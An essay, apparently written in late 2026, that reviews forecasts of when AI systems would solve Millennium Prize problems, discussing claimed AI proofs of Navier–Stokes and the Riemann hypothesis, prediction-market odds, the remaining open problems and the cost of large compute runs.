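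Forecasters were much better at predicting what the answer would be. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* showed a 92% chance that the hypothesis would turn out true if anyone settled it by 2100.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Many people judged AI's mathematical ability by contests and benchmarks, and assumed the Millennium problems were far beyond its reach. Mayland thought FrontierMath's Tier 4 was a somewhat better guide than the olympiad, but he found it hard to draw conclusions from either, because a Millennium problem takes deep thought over a very long time. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025, so caution seemed sensible, but fourteen months later the best score was 97.6%. Even someone who had predicted that rise would have had to guess how it related to open problems.

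A problem's history is also a poor measure of how hard it is for a machine. Mayland noted that the Millennium problems were on average about a century old and that people had solved only one, which he called "not exactly rapid progress". But he warned himself about Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people may be easy for computers, and the reverse. A problem can stay unsolved for a century because it needs an idea nobody has had, because the work is too long for one person, or because the few people who could do it were busy with something else. Witten's remark about "ten Balabans" suggests that the main obstacle to the existence half of Yang–Mills was the amount of work.

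Forecasters also seem to have underestimated test-time compute. A rate of one solution every 25 years assumes that the amount of thinking per year stays about the same, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents may have run for a combined total of about 100 years in 88 hours. Small tests can miss what a large budget makes possible. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in a $300 attempt. A benchmark that allows one attempt will almost certainly record a failure. Ten thousand independent attempts would cost $3 million and have a 63% chance of at least one success, and Lean could identify the correct proof. Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% estimate is too optimistic, but the example helps explain how Astra could solve only two of 68 Erdős problems in the same month that OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem.

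Some of the evidence against an early proof of the Riemann hypothesis was good at the time. In August, Scientific American reported that Claude had quickly given up on the hypothesis itself and turned to a related question. A forecaster who read this would reasonably have expected a proof to be more than three months away.

### Forecasts that came too early

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years, but it took almost forty. The overoptimistic forecasts of the 2020s were closer. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected his company to solve a Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in July 2026 without a solution. OpenAI announced one in September, so Hassabis had the wrong company but was only about two months early. In June 2025 the newspaper El País called a Navier–Stokes solution by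 Javier Gómez-Serrano and Google DeepMind "imminent". By March 2026 traders on the prediction market Manifold gave that solution a 13% chance of appearing by 2027.

Hassabis's claim was the biggest influence on Mayland's 40% forecast. Mayland had to decide whether it was a serious estimate or company publicity, and he expected other forecasters to give it more weight than they did. Taking it seriously helped him, but this is one case, and executives have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

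Other optimists weren't too early. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* summarises the expectations that the founders of Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, discussed in a 2024 interview, and gives a date of 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won with six weeks to spare. thezvi points out that Litt could easily have hedged the bet, since hardly anyone else thought a proof was that likely.

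In July 2026, a writer called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean community actually certified the proof. But in his story the proof fits in a tweet, and Gödel's theorem is overturned the following February. So many people were posting predictions that one of them was likely to get the date right by luck.

### The problems that remain

In September 2026 the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted in a column for RTVI that most or all of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved within five to ten years. He thought he was quite likely to be wrong, and invited readers to laugh at him in 2036. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the five, was solved about two months later. The other four are still open, though AI has made progress on some of them.

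**P versus NP.** The claimed disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Researchers have shown that several standard kinds of argument can't prove P ≠ NP, so an AI trained on existing techniques may need an unusual one. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a solution was September 2072. After the Riemann proof, the chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on real-money markets, and the chance of a verified one within 37 days was put at 16%. thezvi calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. The Riemann proof is a good reason to raise the estimate, but a tenfold rise in a week seems too large given how different the two problems are.

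OpenAI's claimed proof covers only the existence half of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem. In November Witten told Mint that a proof of the mass gap was probably "pretty far off", because a model would have nothing like Balaban's work to build on. He gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs both built on ideas that people had already published. If an AI proved the mass gap without such a starting point, that would be much better evidence that it can invent new methods.

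The **Hodge conjecture** concerns smooth shapes that polynomial equations define in a space with complex coordinates. Topology describes such a shape by features like its holes. Some of these features come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomials also define. The conjecture is that every feature of a certain type, recognisable using calculus, is a combination of the features that come from these smaller shapes. Mathematicians have proved it in special cases.

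**The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture** is about fractions x and y that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ − 25x. That equation has infinitely many solutions, which correspond to right triangles with area 5 whose sides are all fractions, such as 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Each such equation has an L-function, and the conjecture is that the number of its zeros at one particular point, counted with multiplicity, equals the number of independent solutions that generate infinitely many others. Mathematicians have proved this when there is at most one zero at that point. Extending Alpöge's proof to these L-functions would show only that the zeros lie on a certain line, not how many are at that point.

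Neither company claimed a full solution of the Hodge or Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures that autumn. OpenAI's agents had tried both, but the company soon moved them to Navier–Stokes, so their failure is weak evidence of how hard the problems are. Martin Bridson, Clay's president, is more optimistic than Witten about AI in general. According to NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026), he thinks people have no raw intellectual ability that these systems lack.

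### Whether cost or pauses could slow progress

OpenAI estimated that its Navier–Stokes run cost millions of dollars. On 2 December, Globes, relaying a BBC report, gave unattributed estimates that AI companies were spending tens of millions on computing for the Millennium problems. That figure covers the companies' combined efforts, not the Riemann proof alone. A million-dollar prize wouldn't cover even the Navier–Stokes run. The companies have other reasons to spend the money, and OpenAI says it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress.

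Cost therefore affects who can attempt these problems more than whether anyone attempts them. A university department could afford one of OpenAI's typical October results, but not a run with 10,000 agents. A problem that needed a hundred times as much computation as Navier–Stokes would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and even a large company might wait for cheaper models. The company also could not know in advance whether that much computation would be enough.

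A pause in training could delay results that depend on the newest models. OpenAI's model had been in training for only about a week when its agents solved Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released. But people could keep using existing models unless the pause also covered running them. A pause at one company wouldn't stop the others. If OpenAI had stopped training in August, Alpöge and Buckmaster might still have produced their Navier–Stokes proof in November. The Riemann proof might have taken longer, because Alpöge built on an argument from OpenAI's October release.
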